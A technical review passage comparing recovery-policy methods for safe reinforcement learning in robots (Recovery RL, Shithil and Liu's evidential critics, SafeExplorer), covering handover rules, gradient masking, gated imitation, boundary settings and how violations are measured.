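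Early violations also have a lasting effect on the score Thananjeyan and colleagues use, which divides the number of successes so far by the number of violations so far, after adding 1 to each. Suppose two robots both reach 1,000 successes, one with 10 violations and the other with the same 10 plus 50 more at the very beginning. The first scores 91 and the second about 16, even if they have behaved identically ever since. A large difference in score therefore does not show that the robot without pretraining remained more dangerous at the end.

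## Handing over control and learning from mixed experience

A pretrained recovery policy can keep a carton upright while the task policy is still clumsy, but it also changes the experience the task policy learns from. Whenever the recovery policy acts, the robot logs the result of a movement the task policy did not choose. The designer therefore has to decide when to switch control between the policies and what the robot should record when that happens.

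### The handover rule and one pass of the algorithm

Thananjeyan and colleagues apply their rule at every time step. The task policy proposes an action a_task, and the safety critic scores it:

if Q_risk(s, a_task) ≤ ε_risk, the robot carries out a_task

if Q_risk(s, a_task) > ε_risk, the robot carries out a_rec

Here a_rec is the recovery policy's action in the same state. The rule doesn't check a_rec, so the robot carries it out even if the critic rates it riskier than the proposed action.

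The algorithm stores transitions in a task buffer, which starts empty, and a recovery buffer, which starts with the offline data. For example, if the fridge robot's gripper is next to a carton and the threshold is 0.3, one pass goes as follows.

1. Propose. The task policy suggests moving 3 centimetres forward.
2. Score. The critic predicts a risk of 0.42 for this movement.
3. Execute or replace. Since 0.42 is above the threshold, the recovery policy chooses instead, and the gripper moves 1 centimetre back.
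4. Observe. The robot records the new state s′, the reward r = −1 and the violation signal c = 0.
5. Store. The task buffer receives (s, 3 cm forward, s′, −1). The recovery buffer receives (s, 1 cm back, s′, 0).
6. Update. The task policy trains on the task buffer. The recovery policy and the safety critic train on the recovery buffer.

If a carton has fallen or the attempt is over, someone resets the scene. Otherwise the next pass begins from s′, where the task policy makes a new proposal. The recovery policy stays in control only while the critic keeps rejecting these proposals. If the carton is leaning and the task policy proposes a gentle retreat, the robot carries it out.

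The recovery buffer stores the movement the gripper made, because the critic has to learn what real movements lead to. The task buffer pairs the same outcome with a movement the gripper didn't make. The method depends on this mismatch, even though it looks like an error in the log.

### Three triggers

The designs differ in what makes the recovery policy take over.

| Design | The recovery policy takes over when | Depends on the proposed action? | Needs a trained critic? |
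|---|---|---|---|
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | predicted risk is above a threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Shithil and Liu | predicted risk or uncertainty reaches its threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Daneshmand and colleagues | the robot is too far from its normal posture | No | No |

Shithil and Liu use two evidential critics and take the higher of their two risk estimates and the higher of their two uncertainty estimates. They compared handover rules based on risk, uncertainty or both while a task policy was learning. Using both led to 23.5% fewer unsafe events across their three tasks than using risk alone, and 31.1% fewer than using uncertainty alone. In the USB task, it also raised the final success rate by 17 percentage points over risk alone. Uncertainty therefore seems to be a useful addition to a risk estimate but a poor replacement for it, because an action well documented to topple a carton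 has high risk but low uncertainty.

Unsafe events fell by 53.1% in the USB task but by only 13.9% in the nut task, where the critic was weakest. The USB figures come from three training sessions per method. The combined rule also did better both when the recovery policy had to back away from a collision and when it had to free a stuck arm, so the result does not seem to depend on one kind of recovery.

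Daneshmand and colleagues measure distance. For the four-legged Go1, the distance from the normal posture is

√((z − 0.3)² + roll² + pitch²)

where z is the height of the body in metres, and roll and pitch are its sideways and forward tilt in radians. The limit starts at 0.05 and rises by 0.15 over the course of training. At normal height, this allows a tilt of about 3 degrees at first and 11 degrees at the end. A tilt counts as a fall only above 60 degrees, so the recovery policy usually has plenty of room to act.

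Height is different because the formula adds metres to radians. The Go1 also counts as fallen if its body drops below 22 centimetres, which is 8 centimetres under its normal height. Once the limit passes 0.08, about a fifth of the way through training, a robot that sinks without tilting can fall before the recovery policy takes over. A designer can find this gap by reading the formula, but only if they think to check for it.

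A distance trigger also can't stop a dangerous movement before it starts. But it simplifies learning, because the robot's state alone determines which policy is in control.

### Recording the action that was proposed

If the task buffer stored the executed movement, 1 centimetre back, the record would be accurate, and an off-policy algorithm such as SAC could learn from it. But the buffer would contain no information about the forward push that the task policy keeps proposing. If the policy's critic overrated that push, no record would correct the estimate, and the robot would propose the push again each time it reached the carton.

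Storing the proposed action supplies the missing information. Suppose the task policy's critic values the push at −8 and a slower approach from the same spot at −12. The robot proposes the push, the recovery policy moves the gripper back, and the robot steps forward to the same spot and proposes the push again. Each step costs 1, and the discount factor is 0.95. If the critic moves all the way to its new target after each round trip, its value for the push changes as follows:

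−8 → −9.2 → −10.2 → −11.2 → −12.0

After four round trips, the push scores slightly below the slower approach, so the task policy switches. It has learned that proposing the push wastes time, but not that the push would topple the carton.

Thananjeyan and colleagues justify this by treating the recovery policy as part of the environment. The task policy then learns in a world with altered dynamics:

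P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if Q_risk(s, a) ≤ ε_risk

P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a_rec) if Q_risk(s, a) > ε_risk

P is the real probability of reaching s′, and P′ is the probability the task policy experiences. Under P′, a violent push near the carton makes the gripper retreat. Every record in the task buffer is correct under P′, so a standard algorithm can learn from the buffer without changes.

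When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed the relabelling in the block task, the robot rarely succeeded. It had received demonstrations of successful lifting, but these did not make up for the information lost without relabelling.

Shithil and Liu store the executed transitions and describe no relabelling, yet their robot learned to insert the connector in 83% of its final attempts. They did not test the effect of relabelling, so the reason is unclear. One possible reason is that their algorithm keeps training on 50 successful demonstrations throughout online learning, which give the task policy examples of better actions than those the critic rejects. Thananjeyan and colleagues instead used their demonstrations to pretrain the task policy's critic.

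In Thananjeyan and colleagues' method, the altered world also changes during training, because the safety critic and the recovery policy keep learning. The critic may reject a gentle nudge on the first day and allow it on the second. But the task buffer still contains the first day's records, in which the nudge led to a retreat, so the task policy may keep avoiding a movement that is now allowed.

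### Why on-policy learning is harder

An on-policy algorithm such as PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. It assumes that each action appears in the log about as often as the current policy would choose it. Recovery actions break this assumption. Suppose the Go1 begins to tip and the recovery policy thrusts a leg out sideways, an action the task policy would choose once in a million times. The thrust appears in the log every time the robot tips. An update that treats it as the task policy's choice gives it about a million times too much influence.

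Training can also become numerically unstable. PPO computes the ratio between an action's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the previous one. Suppose the task policy draws a joint movement from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, and an update shifts the mean to 0.02. For a typical movement of 0.1, the ratio is 1.05. For a recovery movement of 1.0, five standard deviations from the mean, it is 1.64. A small update can therefore produce a large change in the ratio for actions that the task policy hardly ever takes.

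Daneshmand and colleagues tried including recovery steps in the update, using the probabilities that the task policy gave to the recovery actions. The policy-gradient loss, which PPO tries to reduce, reached about 10⁷, compared with about 10⁻³ in the normal version. Most runs with this change failed to learn the task.

Importance weighting is the standard correction for data that another policy generated. It multiplies each step's contribution by

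w = π_θ(a | s) / μ(a | s)

where π_θ is the task policy, θ stands for its network weights, and μ is the policy that acted. If the task policy would choose an action 1% of the time and the recovery policy chose it 50% of the time, w is 0.02. The action then counts for a fiftieth as much, which cancels its overrepresentation.

Robot movements are continuous, so π_θ and μ are probability densities. A deterministic recovery policy has no density because it puts all its probability on a single movement, such as exactly 1 centimetre back. The density would be zero for every other movement and would have no finite value for that one, so the denominator of w is undefined. Many algorithms cap large weights, but that doesn't help here because there is no weight to cap. This situation is common, since Daneshmand and colleagues' recovery policies and the model-free recovery policy of Thananjeyan and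 colleagues are all deterministic.

Weighting does not solve the problem for random recovery policies either. Daneshmand and colleagues show that it generally estimates a different gradient from the one that improves the composite policy's return. Its variance was also up to 13 orders of magnitude greater than their own method's. Capping the weights at 10 kept the updates stable but reduced the Ant's reward by 40%.

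### The masked gradient

Daneshmand and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving recovery actions out of the calculation. Their method follows from writing down the probability of a whole attempt τ, in which the task policy acts inside the safe region and the recovery policy acts outside it:

p(τ) = p(s₁) × ∏_inside π_θ(a_t | s_t) × ∏_outside μ(a_t | s_t) × ∏_all P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The four factors cover the starting state, the task policy's choices, the recovery policy's choices and the environment's responses.

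The aim is to find how the composite policy's expected return J_mix changes when the weights θ change. A standard identity says that the gradient of p(τ) equals p(τ) times the gradient of log p(τ). The logarithm turns the products into sums, and every term without θ then has a gradient of zero. The starting state does not depend on θ. Neither does the environment, nor a recovery policy that stays fixed. Only the task policy's choices remain:

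∇J_mix = expected value of [ Σ_inside ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ] × R(τ)

R(τ) is the return of the attempt. Each term ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t), called a score, is the direction in which to change the weights to make a_t more likely. The formula needs no density for the recovery policy, so it also holds when that policy is deterministic.

The return includes the recovery steps even though the sum skips them. Suppose the Go1 takes an overlong stride at step 3, tilts past the limit and needs 20 steps to recover. Those 20 steps contribute no scores to the sum, but they lower the return that follows the stride, so the update makes the stride less likely. If the algorithm deleted the recovery from the attempt, the stride would look harmless because the robot would seem to have stepped from one good posture to another.

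In practice, Daneshmand and colleagues replace R(τ) with PPO's usual estimate of how much better each action turned out than the critic predicted. They average only over the steps inside the safe region. Because the number of such steps varies, the average has a slight bias, which they put at 0.01% to 0.1%. PPO's own approximations also remain.

They also change what PPO's critic learns about recoveries. During training, recovery steps earn no task reward. If the environment and the recovery policy are deterministic, the value of a state from which a recovery takes k steps and succeeds is exactly

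V(s_t) = γᵏ V(s_{t+k})

so the program can calculate it from the value of the state where the task policy resumes. With γ at 0.99, a 20-step recovery leaves 82% of that value, and the Ant's average recovery of 159 steps leaves 20%. The task policy therefore has a reason to avoid needing help, even though its reward contains no penalty for it.

The proof requires that the state alone determines which policy acts. As Daneshmand and colleagues point out, it does not cover the risk-based triggers. If the critic evaluates proposed actions, changing the task policy also changes how often the recovery policy acts in a given state. The recovery part of the formula then depends on θ and no longer drops out.

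They also describe Recovery RL's relabelling as a source of bias when an on-policy algorithm uses it, which seems too strong. Outside the safe region, the robot discards the proposed action, so that action doesn't affect what happens next. If the update uses the proposed action and the probability with which the task policy proposed it, the terms from these steps average to zero. They add noise to the gradient but no bias, at least before PPO's approximations. The same reasoning covers triggers that depend on the proposed action, provided that the safety critic and the recovery policy stay fixed during each batch of data collection. Bias arises when the update credits the task policy with the action that the recovery policy carried out.

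### Copying only the recoveries that worked

The masked gradient tells the task policy that leaving the safe region was a mistake, but not what to do once outside. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore add a term that trains the task policy to imitate successful recoveries:

L = −(λ / N) Σ_outside σ log π_θ(a_rec | s_t)

N is the number of recovery steps in the batch, and λ sets the strength of imitation, normally 0.001. The outcome gate σ is 1 for every step in a recovery that returned the robot to the safe region, and 0 for every step in one that ended in a fall. If a batch contains a 20-step recovery that succeeded and a 15-step one that failed, the task policy learns to imitate the 20 actions and ignores the other 15. Because σ depends only on the final outcome, the policy also learns to imitate any clumsy movements in a successful recovery.

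Comparing versions of the method gives an idea of what each part contributes. The figures are average rewards near the end of training, with the recovery policy available.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 4,884 | 1,364 | 6,004 |
| Mask | 1,982 | 222 | 4,374 |
| Mask and calculated recovery values | 3,870 | 174 | 4,473 |
| Mask, calculated values and gated imitation | 3,855 | 2,698 | 5,509 |

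Removing the bias alone did not raise the reward. The version without a mask earned the highest reward on the HalfCheetah and the Go1, but it fell between 3.4 and 11 times as often as the complete method across the three robots. The mask excludes every recovery step from the policy update, so the task policy has less to learn from until the other parts compensate. The individual differences are also uncertain, since the third version scored 2,608 on the HalfCheetah instead of 3,870 in another batch of ten runs.

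Imitation mattered most for the Ant, whose recovery policy is the least reliable. The third version has no imitation term, so the gain of about 2,500 comes from imitation and the gate together. Better evidence for the gate comes from a softer alternative that weighted each recovery action by how much the estimated value had changed by the end of the recovery. This alternative also pushed the task policy away from actions in failed recoveries, and the Ant scored only 663 with it. A fall does not mean that every action before it was wrong, since some may have been the best available.

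Imitation also made the recovery policy's work easier. Daneshmand and colleagues counted how often one trained robot of each type left the safe region, and found that robots trained without gated imitation did so 2.1 to 4.2 times as often as those trained with it. The Ant also got through 91% of these exits without falling when trained with gated imitation, compared with 70% when trained without it, even though the recovery policy was the same. With imitation, the task policy had apparently learned to leave the safe region in ways that the recovery policy could handle.

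### Repeated switching and conflict

The task policy and the recovery policy can work against each other. The robot has to fetch milk that stands among cartons it must not tip, so the task reward draws the gripper towards the cartons and the recovery policy moves it away. Once the gripper has retreated far enough for a proposal to pass, the task policy moves it forward again. The robot may spend much of an attempt going back and forth, causing no damage but making no progress.

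Shithil and Liu report such switching near the point of failure early in training, when the task policy keeps proposing unacceptable actions. In the USB run they plotted, the switching became less common as the task policy improved. After 175 minutes the robot succeeded 84% of the time and took 7.6 seconds per cycle, compared with 69% and 11.4 seconds for a robot using the SQRL-style critic. This comparison covers only one run of each method, and Shithil and Liu list better switching as future work.

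All three designs use the same limit for taking control and for giving it back. A common engineering remedy is to use two limits. For example, the recovery policy might take over at a predicted risk of 0.3 and keep control until the risk of the task policy's proposed actions fell below 0.15. This would replace many short interruptions with fewer long ones. However, it would also keep the gripper away from the carton for longer, so the task policy would get less of the practice it needs there.

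Another approach is to discourage the task policy from entering states that require recovery. In 2022, Yang and colleagues published a method for legged robots that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the recovery policy acts. Unlike a penalty for falling, this gives the task policy feedback before the robot falls. Daneshmand and colleagues adapted the idea to their own set-up and tried three penalty sizes. On the Go1, raising the penalty from 1 to 3 per recovery step increased the reward from 1,977 to 2,513, still less than half of what their own method earned. On the Ant, none of the three penalties produced a working policy.

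The task policy learns from a penalty that it needed help, and imitation also teaches it how to recover. But imitating too strongly conflicts with the task, because the recovery policy has learned only to stand upright. When Daneshmand and colleagues raised the imitation weight λ from 0.001 to 1, the Ant's reward dropped from 2,936 to 1,010 and it fell far more often.

### How tight the boundary should be

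A boundary that is too tight can stop the robot from learning the task at all. Daneshmand and colleagues tested this by fixing the radius of the safe region at different fractions of its usual maximum. The last row shows their normal method, in which the radius grows during training.

| Radius | Ant reward | Ant falls | Go1 reward | Go1 falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 990 | 4 | 2,852 | 2,010 |
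| 50% | 1,322 | 8,233 | 5,409 | 390 |
| 75% | 724 | 17,854 | 5,558 | 813 |
| 100% | 469 | 25,700 | 5,817 | 1,466 |
| Growing | 2,698 | 866 | 5,509 | 830 |

With the tightest boundary, the Ant fell only four times in 8 million steps, but it had apparently learned nothing about running. Its reward includes 1 point for every step it stays upright, and an attempt lasts at most 1,000 steps, so its total of 990 is about what it would earn by standing still.

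On the Go1, the tightest boundary led to the lowest reward and the most falls. This may be because normal walking kept taking the robot outside such a small region, so the recovery policy repeatedly interrupted it mid-stride.

Letting the radius grow gave the Ant a better combination of reward and falls than any constant radius. The task policy first learns to keep its balance close to the normal posture and then gets more freedom. For the Go1, a constant radius of 50% gave nearly the same reward as a growing one, with less than half as many falls. But a designer would have to find that radius by trial and error, and a physical robot would fall during the search.

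In theory, the least restrictive safe boundary lies just before the dead ends, the states where even the best possible recovery would fail. The value that Seo and colleagues' filter computes turns negative at this boundary. If an arm moving at full speed needs three steps to stop, the boundary is three steps from the carton. Placing it at ten steps would forbid seven steps of harmless movement, including much of the practice that the task policy needs.

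The widest boundary assumes a perfect recovery. If the real recovery policy takes four steps to stop the arm, a boundary at three steps guarantees a collision. The best place for the boundary therefore depends on the robot's actual recovery policy and on how accurately the robot can tell where it is.

Setting the threshold for a risk-based trigger involves the same choice. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that, with γ_risk fixed, their method completed the block task with fairly few violations over a range of risk thresholds. When Shithil and Liu changed both of their thresholds by 20%, the success rate changed by less than 9% in every task. These results suggest that the threshold doesn't have to be exact, although a designer starting from a guess could be off by more than 20%.

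### Can the fallback be removed after training?

A task policy trained with relabelled actions may depend on the recovery policy without any sign of it in the log. It learns to avoid proposing a violent push near the carton only if the resulting retreat earns less reward than the alternatives. Otherwise it may keep proposing the push, which will knock the carton over once someone removes the recovery policy.

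Daneshmand and colleagues give a mathematical limit on how much the return can change when the task policy acts alone. If J is the return without the fallback, then

|J − J_mix| ≤ 2 r_max β / (1 − γ)²

where r_max is the largest possible reward per step and β is the discounted share of time that the task policy would spend outside the safe region on its own. At their γ of 0.99, the limit is useful only if β is below 1%. At 1% it equals 200 r_max, the largest difference that could ever occur. β is also impossible to measure during training, because the fallback keeps bringing the robot back. The formula does show that the gap closes if the task policy learns to stay inside the region, but whether it has learned this requires a test.

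They therefore froze the trained policies, switched off the recovery policy and let the robots run. The Ant earned 3,124 with 90 falls. The next-best version of their method earned 1,215 with 460 falls, and ordinary PPO, which had never had a fallback, earned 299 with 939 falls. So the Ant had learned to stay upright by itself most of the time, probably in large part through imitation, since the versions without imitation did much worse.

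On the HalfCheetah, the best versions did about equally well without the fallback, perhaps partly because the robot had already practised without it. Its safe region grew during training until it included practically every posture short of a fall. In a separate test with the radius fixed at its maximum, the recovery policy never took over in ten runs, so the last part of normal training was effectively ordinary PPO. A declining intervention rate is weak evidence of a safer task policy if the safe region was growing at the same time.

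The Go1 still relied on its recovery policy after 16 million steps of training, with that policy acting about 5% of the time. When run without recovery, the Go1 earned less reward than it had with it, but more than Go1s trained with other methods and also run without recovery. Daneshmand and colleagues conclude that the recovery policy should remain in place permanently.

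## How much the method reduces violations

A permanent fallback is worth having only if the robot has clearly fewer accidents with it than with simpler protection or none. All three main studies measured this, but against different alternatives. Thananjeyan and colleagues compared using two policies with using a single policy trained to do the task safely. Shithil and Liu mainly compared different ways of triggering the same recovery policy, and Daneshmand and colleagues mainly compared their method with an unprotected learner.

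### Two policies against one

Thananjeyan and colleagues ran every method ten times in each of six simulated tasks: the three navigation tasks, Image Maze and the two block tasks. On the surgical robot they ran each method three times. All the methods learned the task with SAC, and six of them had no recovery policy:

- **Unconstrained:** maximises the task reward and ignores violations.
- **Reward penalty:** subtracts a fixed amount λ from the reward for each violation.
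- **Lagrangian relaxation:** adds λ times the excess of predicted risk over the limit to the loss that the policy minimises. It raises λ while the risk is above the limit and lowers it otherwise.
- **SQRL:** does the same, and also redraws any proposed action whose predicted risk is above the threshold.
- **RSPO (risk-sensitive policy optimisation):** starts with a large λ and lowers it to zero, so that caution comes first and the task later.
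- **RCPO (reward-constrained policy optimisation):** subtracts λ times the predicted risk from the reward and adjusts λ as Lagrangian relaxation does.

The last four methods used a safety critic pretrained on the same staged accidents as Recovery RL's critic, so comparing them with Recovery RL shows what the second policy adds. The unconstrained and penalty methods learned nothing from the staged accidents, so a comparison with them measures the combined effect of the second policy and the data.

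The score was the ratio described earlier, (successes + 1) / (violations + 1), counted from the start of online learning. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation, and 3 times on the robot. Most of the gain came from having far fewer violations, since the other methods often completed the task about as many times. In the basic block task, the planning version of the recovery policy had the most successes and the fewest violations.

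In the moving-arm version of the block task, Recovery RL had a better ratio of successes to violations than the next best method but succeeded less often. It was not the safest method in every task, but it succeeded more often than any method that was safer. The robot experiment was smaller, and the improvement Thananjeyan and colleagues report there is specifically over the unconstrained method and Lagrangian relaxation.

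The researchers tuned every method to maximise the ratio, but their procedure slightly favoured Recovery RL. They first chose the risk discount factor and threshold that suited Recovery RL, then used the same values for the other methods with a safety critic, which might have done better with their own. However, in the block task, the penalty-based methods were more sensitive to λ than Recovery RL was to its threshold. A designer who could not do much tuning on a real robot might therefore see a larger gap between Recovery RL and those methods.

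### What the ratio hides

A single score makes it easy to rank methods, but very different robots can get the same one.

| Successes | Violations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 49 | 99 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0 | 10 |
| 999 | 99 | 10 |
| 999 | 1 | 500 |
| 999 | 0 | 1,000 |

A robot that never moves scores twice as high as one that succeeds 49 times and causes 99 accidents. A robot with 9 successes and no accidents scores the same as one with 999 successes and 99 accidents, though few people would find both acceptable.

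The ratio is also very sensitive when violations are rare. A robot's first violation halves its score. If two methods succeed equally often, a factor of 20 between them could mean 19 violations versus none, or 1,999 versus 99. Averaging over runs can make this worse. If nine runs score 10 and a tenth scores 1,000 because it happened to have no violations, the mean is 109.

The ratio also depends on the length of training. Suppose one robot tips 9 cartons in its first 100 attempts and none afterwards, while another tips one in every ten attempts throughout. If every other attempt succeeds, their ratios are 9.2 and 8.3 after 100 attempts, and 99 and 8.9 after 1,000. The first robot's ratio goes from 1.1 times the second's to 11 times, although neither robot has changed its behaviour since the hundredth attempt.

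Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore also plot successes and violations separately, which shows the lower success count in the moving-arm task. They plot the reward per attempt as well, leaving out attempts that ended in a violation. This favors reckless methods by excluding their worst attempts, but Recovery RL generally reached good solutions sooner even so. None of these measures includes the staged accidents in the offline data.

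### Unsafe events during three hours of practice

Shithil and Liu report unsafe events and success rates separately. They trained each method in three separate three-hour sessions on the real USB task and in five runs on each simulated task. They counted unsafe events throughout training, then measured success by testing the final policy 50 times after each hardware session and 20 times after each simulated run.

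The table gives the average number of unsafe events per session or run, followed by the final success rate. The first row is SERL, the robot-learning system that also trains the task policy in the paper's method. The last three rows use the same recovery policy with different triggers.

| Method | USB insertion | Block stack | Nut and peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 56 / 71% | 270 / 67% | 450 / 52% |
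| Penalty for violations | 37 / 70% | 281 / 71% | 410 / 55% |
| Recovery, SQRL-style critic | 35 / 68% | 220 / 75% | 358 / 61% |
| Recovery, evidential critic, risk only | 32 / 66% | 234 / 77% | 360 / 63% |
| Recovery, evidential critic, risk and uncertainty | 15 / 83% | 154 / 81% | 310 / 67% |

With no fallback, the real robot had an unsafe event about every three minutes. The interval rose to five minutes with the SQRL-style critic and twelve with the full method. The standard deviations of the three USB counts were between 3 and 7 events, so the drop from 35 to 15 is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only three sessions per method.

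These results show how much of the reduction comes from having a recovery policy and how much comes from using it at the right time. In the USB task, adding the policy with an SQRL-style trigger removed 21 unsafe events per session, and switching to the better trigger removed another 20. Replacing the critic without using its uncertainty made little difference. In the two simulated tasks, the recovery policy with the SQRL-style critic cut unsafe events by about a fifth, and the full method cut them by 43% for the blocks and 31% for the nut.

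Besides improving safety, the full method had the highest success rate in all three tasks, perhaps because a robot that jams less often gets more useful practice. With the SQRL-style critic, however, USB success was no higher than with no fallback. Training can also remain dangerous, with an average of 310 unsafe events per run on the nut task.

The sessions had a fixed length, and the counts are not adjusted for how many attempts each robot made in that time. In the one pair of USB runs that Shithil and Liu plotted, the full method had shorter cycles by the end. If that was typical, its advantage was larger per attempt than per session.

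### Falls while learning to walk

The method reduces violations most in simulated walking and running. Daneshmand and colleagues trained every method ten times on each robot, for 8 million steps on the HalfCheetah and the Ant and 16 million on the Go1. The table gives the average number of falls over all of training, and the Ant's final reward.

| Method | HalfCheetah falls | Ant falls | Go1 falls | Ant reward |
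|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no protection | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 | 259 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 | 1,530 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 | 1,153 |
| Recovery RL, adapted to PPO | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 | 76 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 | 2,698 |

With SafeExplorer, which uses a masked gradient and gated imitation, the HalfCheetah fell 255 times less often than with PPO, the Ant 43 times less often and the Go1 21 times less often. SafeExplorer's final reward was at least as high as PPO's on all three robots.

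The factor of 255 is the least certain because it comes from dividing by a very small number of falls. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 148 to 491. A separate batch of ten runs with the same settings averaged 33 falls instead of 15, which would lower the factor to about 118 against the same PPO result. The factors also depend on where the designer puts the boundary of the safe region. When the boundary was so wide that the Go1's recovery policy almost never acted, the factor was only 1.6.

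Even the lower fall rates would be hard on a physical robot. The Go1 acts every hundredth of a second, so 16 million steps take about 44 hours. At the measured rates, it would fall every 9 seconds with PPO and every 3 minutes with SafeExplorer.

Stopping training earlier may avoid some of those falls. Daneshmand and colleagues also counted the falls before each robot's average reward first reached a fixed level and stayed there for a while. Every SafeExplorer run on the Ant reached that level, with an average of 24 falls beforehand across the middle half of the runs. No run with PPO, the two constrained methods or the adapted Recovery RL reached it. Most of the 866 falls therefore came after the Ant could run well, when the growing safe region let its body sink further before the recovery policy acted. In another batch with a wider boundary, training twice as long raised the Ant's falls from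 1,058 to 4,227 without improving its reward.

Daneshmand and colleagues also tested Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot that falls over quickly, but left it out of their main results. With a carefully calibrated boundary and a good recovery policy, falls dropped from 37,954 to 9,634, a factor of 3.9. The final reward was a quarter lower than PPO's.

### When a penalty or a constraint is enough

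CPO (constrained policy optimisation) and PPO-Lagrangian train a single policy to earn reward while keeping an expected cost below a limit. CPO restricts each update so that the predicted cost stays within the limit, while PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a penalty during training. Daneshmand and colleagues set the cost at 1 per fall and the limit at 0.05 per attempt, which allows one fall in every 20 attempts.

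On the HalfCheetah, both methods met the limit and fell about as rarely as SafeExplorer. Their final reward was lower, about 2,750 compared with 3,855, but they reached a modest reward of 2,400 after about one fall, compared with eight for SafeExplorer. If staying upright is easy and the task is undemanding, a constraint can be enough without a second policy.

The Ant and the Go1 were harder. On the Ant, CPO fell about as many times as SafeExplorer but earned less than half the reward, and its final cost was 0.10, twice the limit. On the Go1, CPO's cost reached 0.96, meaning nearly every attempt ended in a fall, and it fell more than twice as often as unprotected PPO. PPO-Lagrangian's final cost on the Go1 was 0.38.

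A constrained algorithm may never find a policy that satisfies its constraint, and it has no recovery policy to protect the robot while it searches. SafeExplorer also had a head start because its recovery policy had already learned to stand up in separate training, while CPO and PPO-Lagrangian began with no training.

Poor tuning could still explain these failures. Daneshmand and colleagues say it does not, but they ran both constrained methods largely on the default settings of a standard software package. They also tried another cost signal, which assigned a cost of 1 to every step outside the safe region and allowed a total of 5 per attempt. On the Ant, both methods met this limit, but the robot still fell at least 8,384 times with each. This is probably because a fall ends the attempt, so a robot that topples quickly spends only a few steps outside the region. Limiting a proxy for accidents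 may therefore fail to prevent the accidents themselves.

Fixed penalties had mixed results. Thananjeyan and colleagues included one partly because it worked surprisingly well for such a simple method. In Shithil and Liu's USB task, the penalty did about as well as the recovery policy with an SQRL-style critic, with 37 unsafe events and 70% success compared with 35 and 68%. The recovery policy had a clearer advantage in the two simulated tasks. In the block task, the penalised robot had slightly more unsafe events than SERL with no protection. On this evidence, a recovery policy's advantage over a penalty depends heavily on the trigger.

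### Recovery RL as a baseline in later work

Both later studies compare their methods with one derived from Recovery RL, but neither runs the original. Shithil and Liu's SQRL-style baseline is fairly close to it, since a critic that predicts only risk triggers the switch to a recovery policy. But that policy was trained on human-steered recoveries and stayed fixed during online learning. The comparison therefore tests the trigger and provides little evidence of how Recovery RL's own recovery policy would have handled a USB connector.

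Daneshmand and colleagues adapted Recovery RL to PPO. Their version keeps the original's relabelling of actions but has no learned safety critic or off-policy training, and it uses the same distance trigger and fixed recovery policy as SafeExplorer. They wanted to vary only how the algorithm uses data from recoveries, so the test isolates that choice better but is a weaker test of Recovery RL.

The difference matters most on the Ant, where the adapted version fell more often than PPO and learned almost nothing. This shows that relabelling inside PPO did not work when the recovery policy was unreliable. It does not show that the original would fail, because the original can reject a dangerous action before the robot carries it out, reuse past experience from a buffer and keep improving its recovery policy. Daneshmand and colleagues accept that relabelling makes sense in the off-policy setting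 it was designed for.

On the other two robots, even this reduced version fell less often than PPO, by a factor of 3 on the HalfCheetah and 10 on the Go1. The HalfCheetah figure is unreliable because a second batch with the same settings averaged 2,852 falls instead of 1,298. Each robot was also tested with three boundary sizes. On the Go1, the tightest boundary resulted in 1,566 falls, which was not clearly different from SafeExplorer's 830 in a statistical test, though the reward with that boundary was much lower. On the Ant, the best version still fell 15,628 times and never learned to run.

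### What cannot be compared across the studies

A reduction of 255 times sounds far better than one of 57%, but the two figures answer different questions.

| Study | What counts as a violation | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | Collision or toppled object | Next best method | Ratio 2 to 20 times higher in simulation, 3 times on a robot |
| Shithil and Liu | Harmful contact, dropped object or jam | Same recovery policy, SQRL-style critic | 13% to 57% fewer unsafe events |
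| Daneshmand and colleagues | Fall | PPO with no protection | 21 to 255 times fewer falls |

Comparing the method with an unprotected learner in both later studies narrows the gap only a little. SERL had 3.7 times as many unsafe events as Shithil and Liu's full method in the USB task, 1.8 times as many with the blocks and 1.5 times as many with the nut. These factors are still much smaller than those for walking, but that doesn't make the method worse, because the tasks and the reference learners differ. SERL had 50 successful demonstrations to learn from, while PPO started from scratch and fell every few seconds on two of the robots, which left far more accidents to prevent. A walking robot can also return to a standing posture when something goes wrong, whereas a robot inserting a connector has to keep going back to the place where it might jam.

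The three studies also cannot all be put on the ratio scale. Shithil and Liu measured success only after training, and Daneshmand and colleagues mainly report reward, which has no fixed relation to the number of completed tasks.

The two hardware experiments, each with three runs per method, are probably the best guide for someone with a physical robot. The surgical robot's ratio was 3 times that of the next best method, and the USB robot had 2.3 times fewer unsafe events than it did with the SQRL-style critic. Both gains are useful but much smaller than the largest ones in simulation.

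## When the fallback fails and what can be guaranteed

Even the best methods in these studies still had some accidents. A designer can reduce the number further only by knowing which part of the fallback failed. Ruling accidents out altogether requires a proof, and the available proofs rely on assumptions about the robot that learning from data does not establish.

### Three kinds of failure

Suppose the task policy is about to knock over a carton. In a missed alarm, the critic rates the push as low risk, so the task policy stays in control and knocks the carton over. In a late alarm, the critic flags the danger only when the gripper is moving too fast to stop. In a failed recovery, the alarm comes in time, but the recovery policy moves the gripper the wrong way.

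The fallback prevents an accident only if all three parts work:

probability of a violation = 1 − d × t × r

Here d is the share of dangerous situations that set off the alarm, t is the share of those alarms that come in time, and r is the share of timely alarms after which the recovery policy succeeds. If each is 90%, the fallback fails in about 27% of dangerous situations.

More varied examples of violations should reduce missed alarms. A lower risk threshold makes alarms earlier but interrupts the task policy more often. If recoveries fail, the recovery policy itself has to improve, which may require new demonstrations or a different training method.

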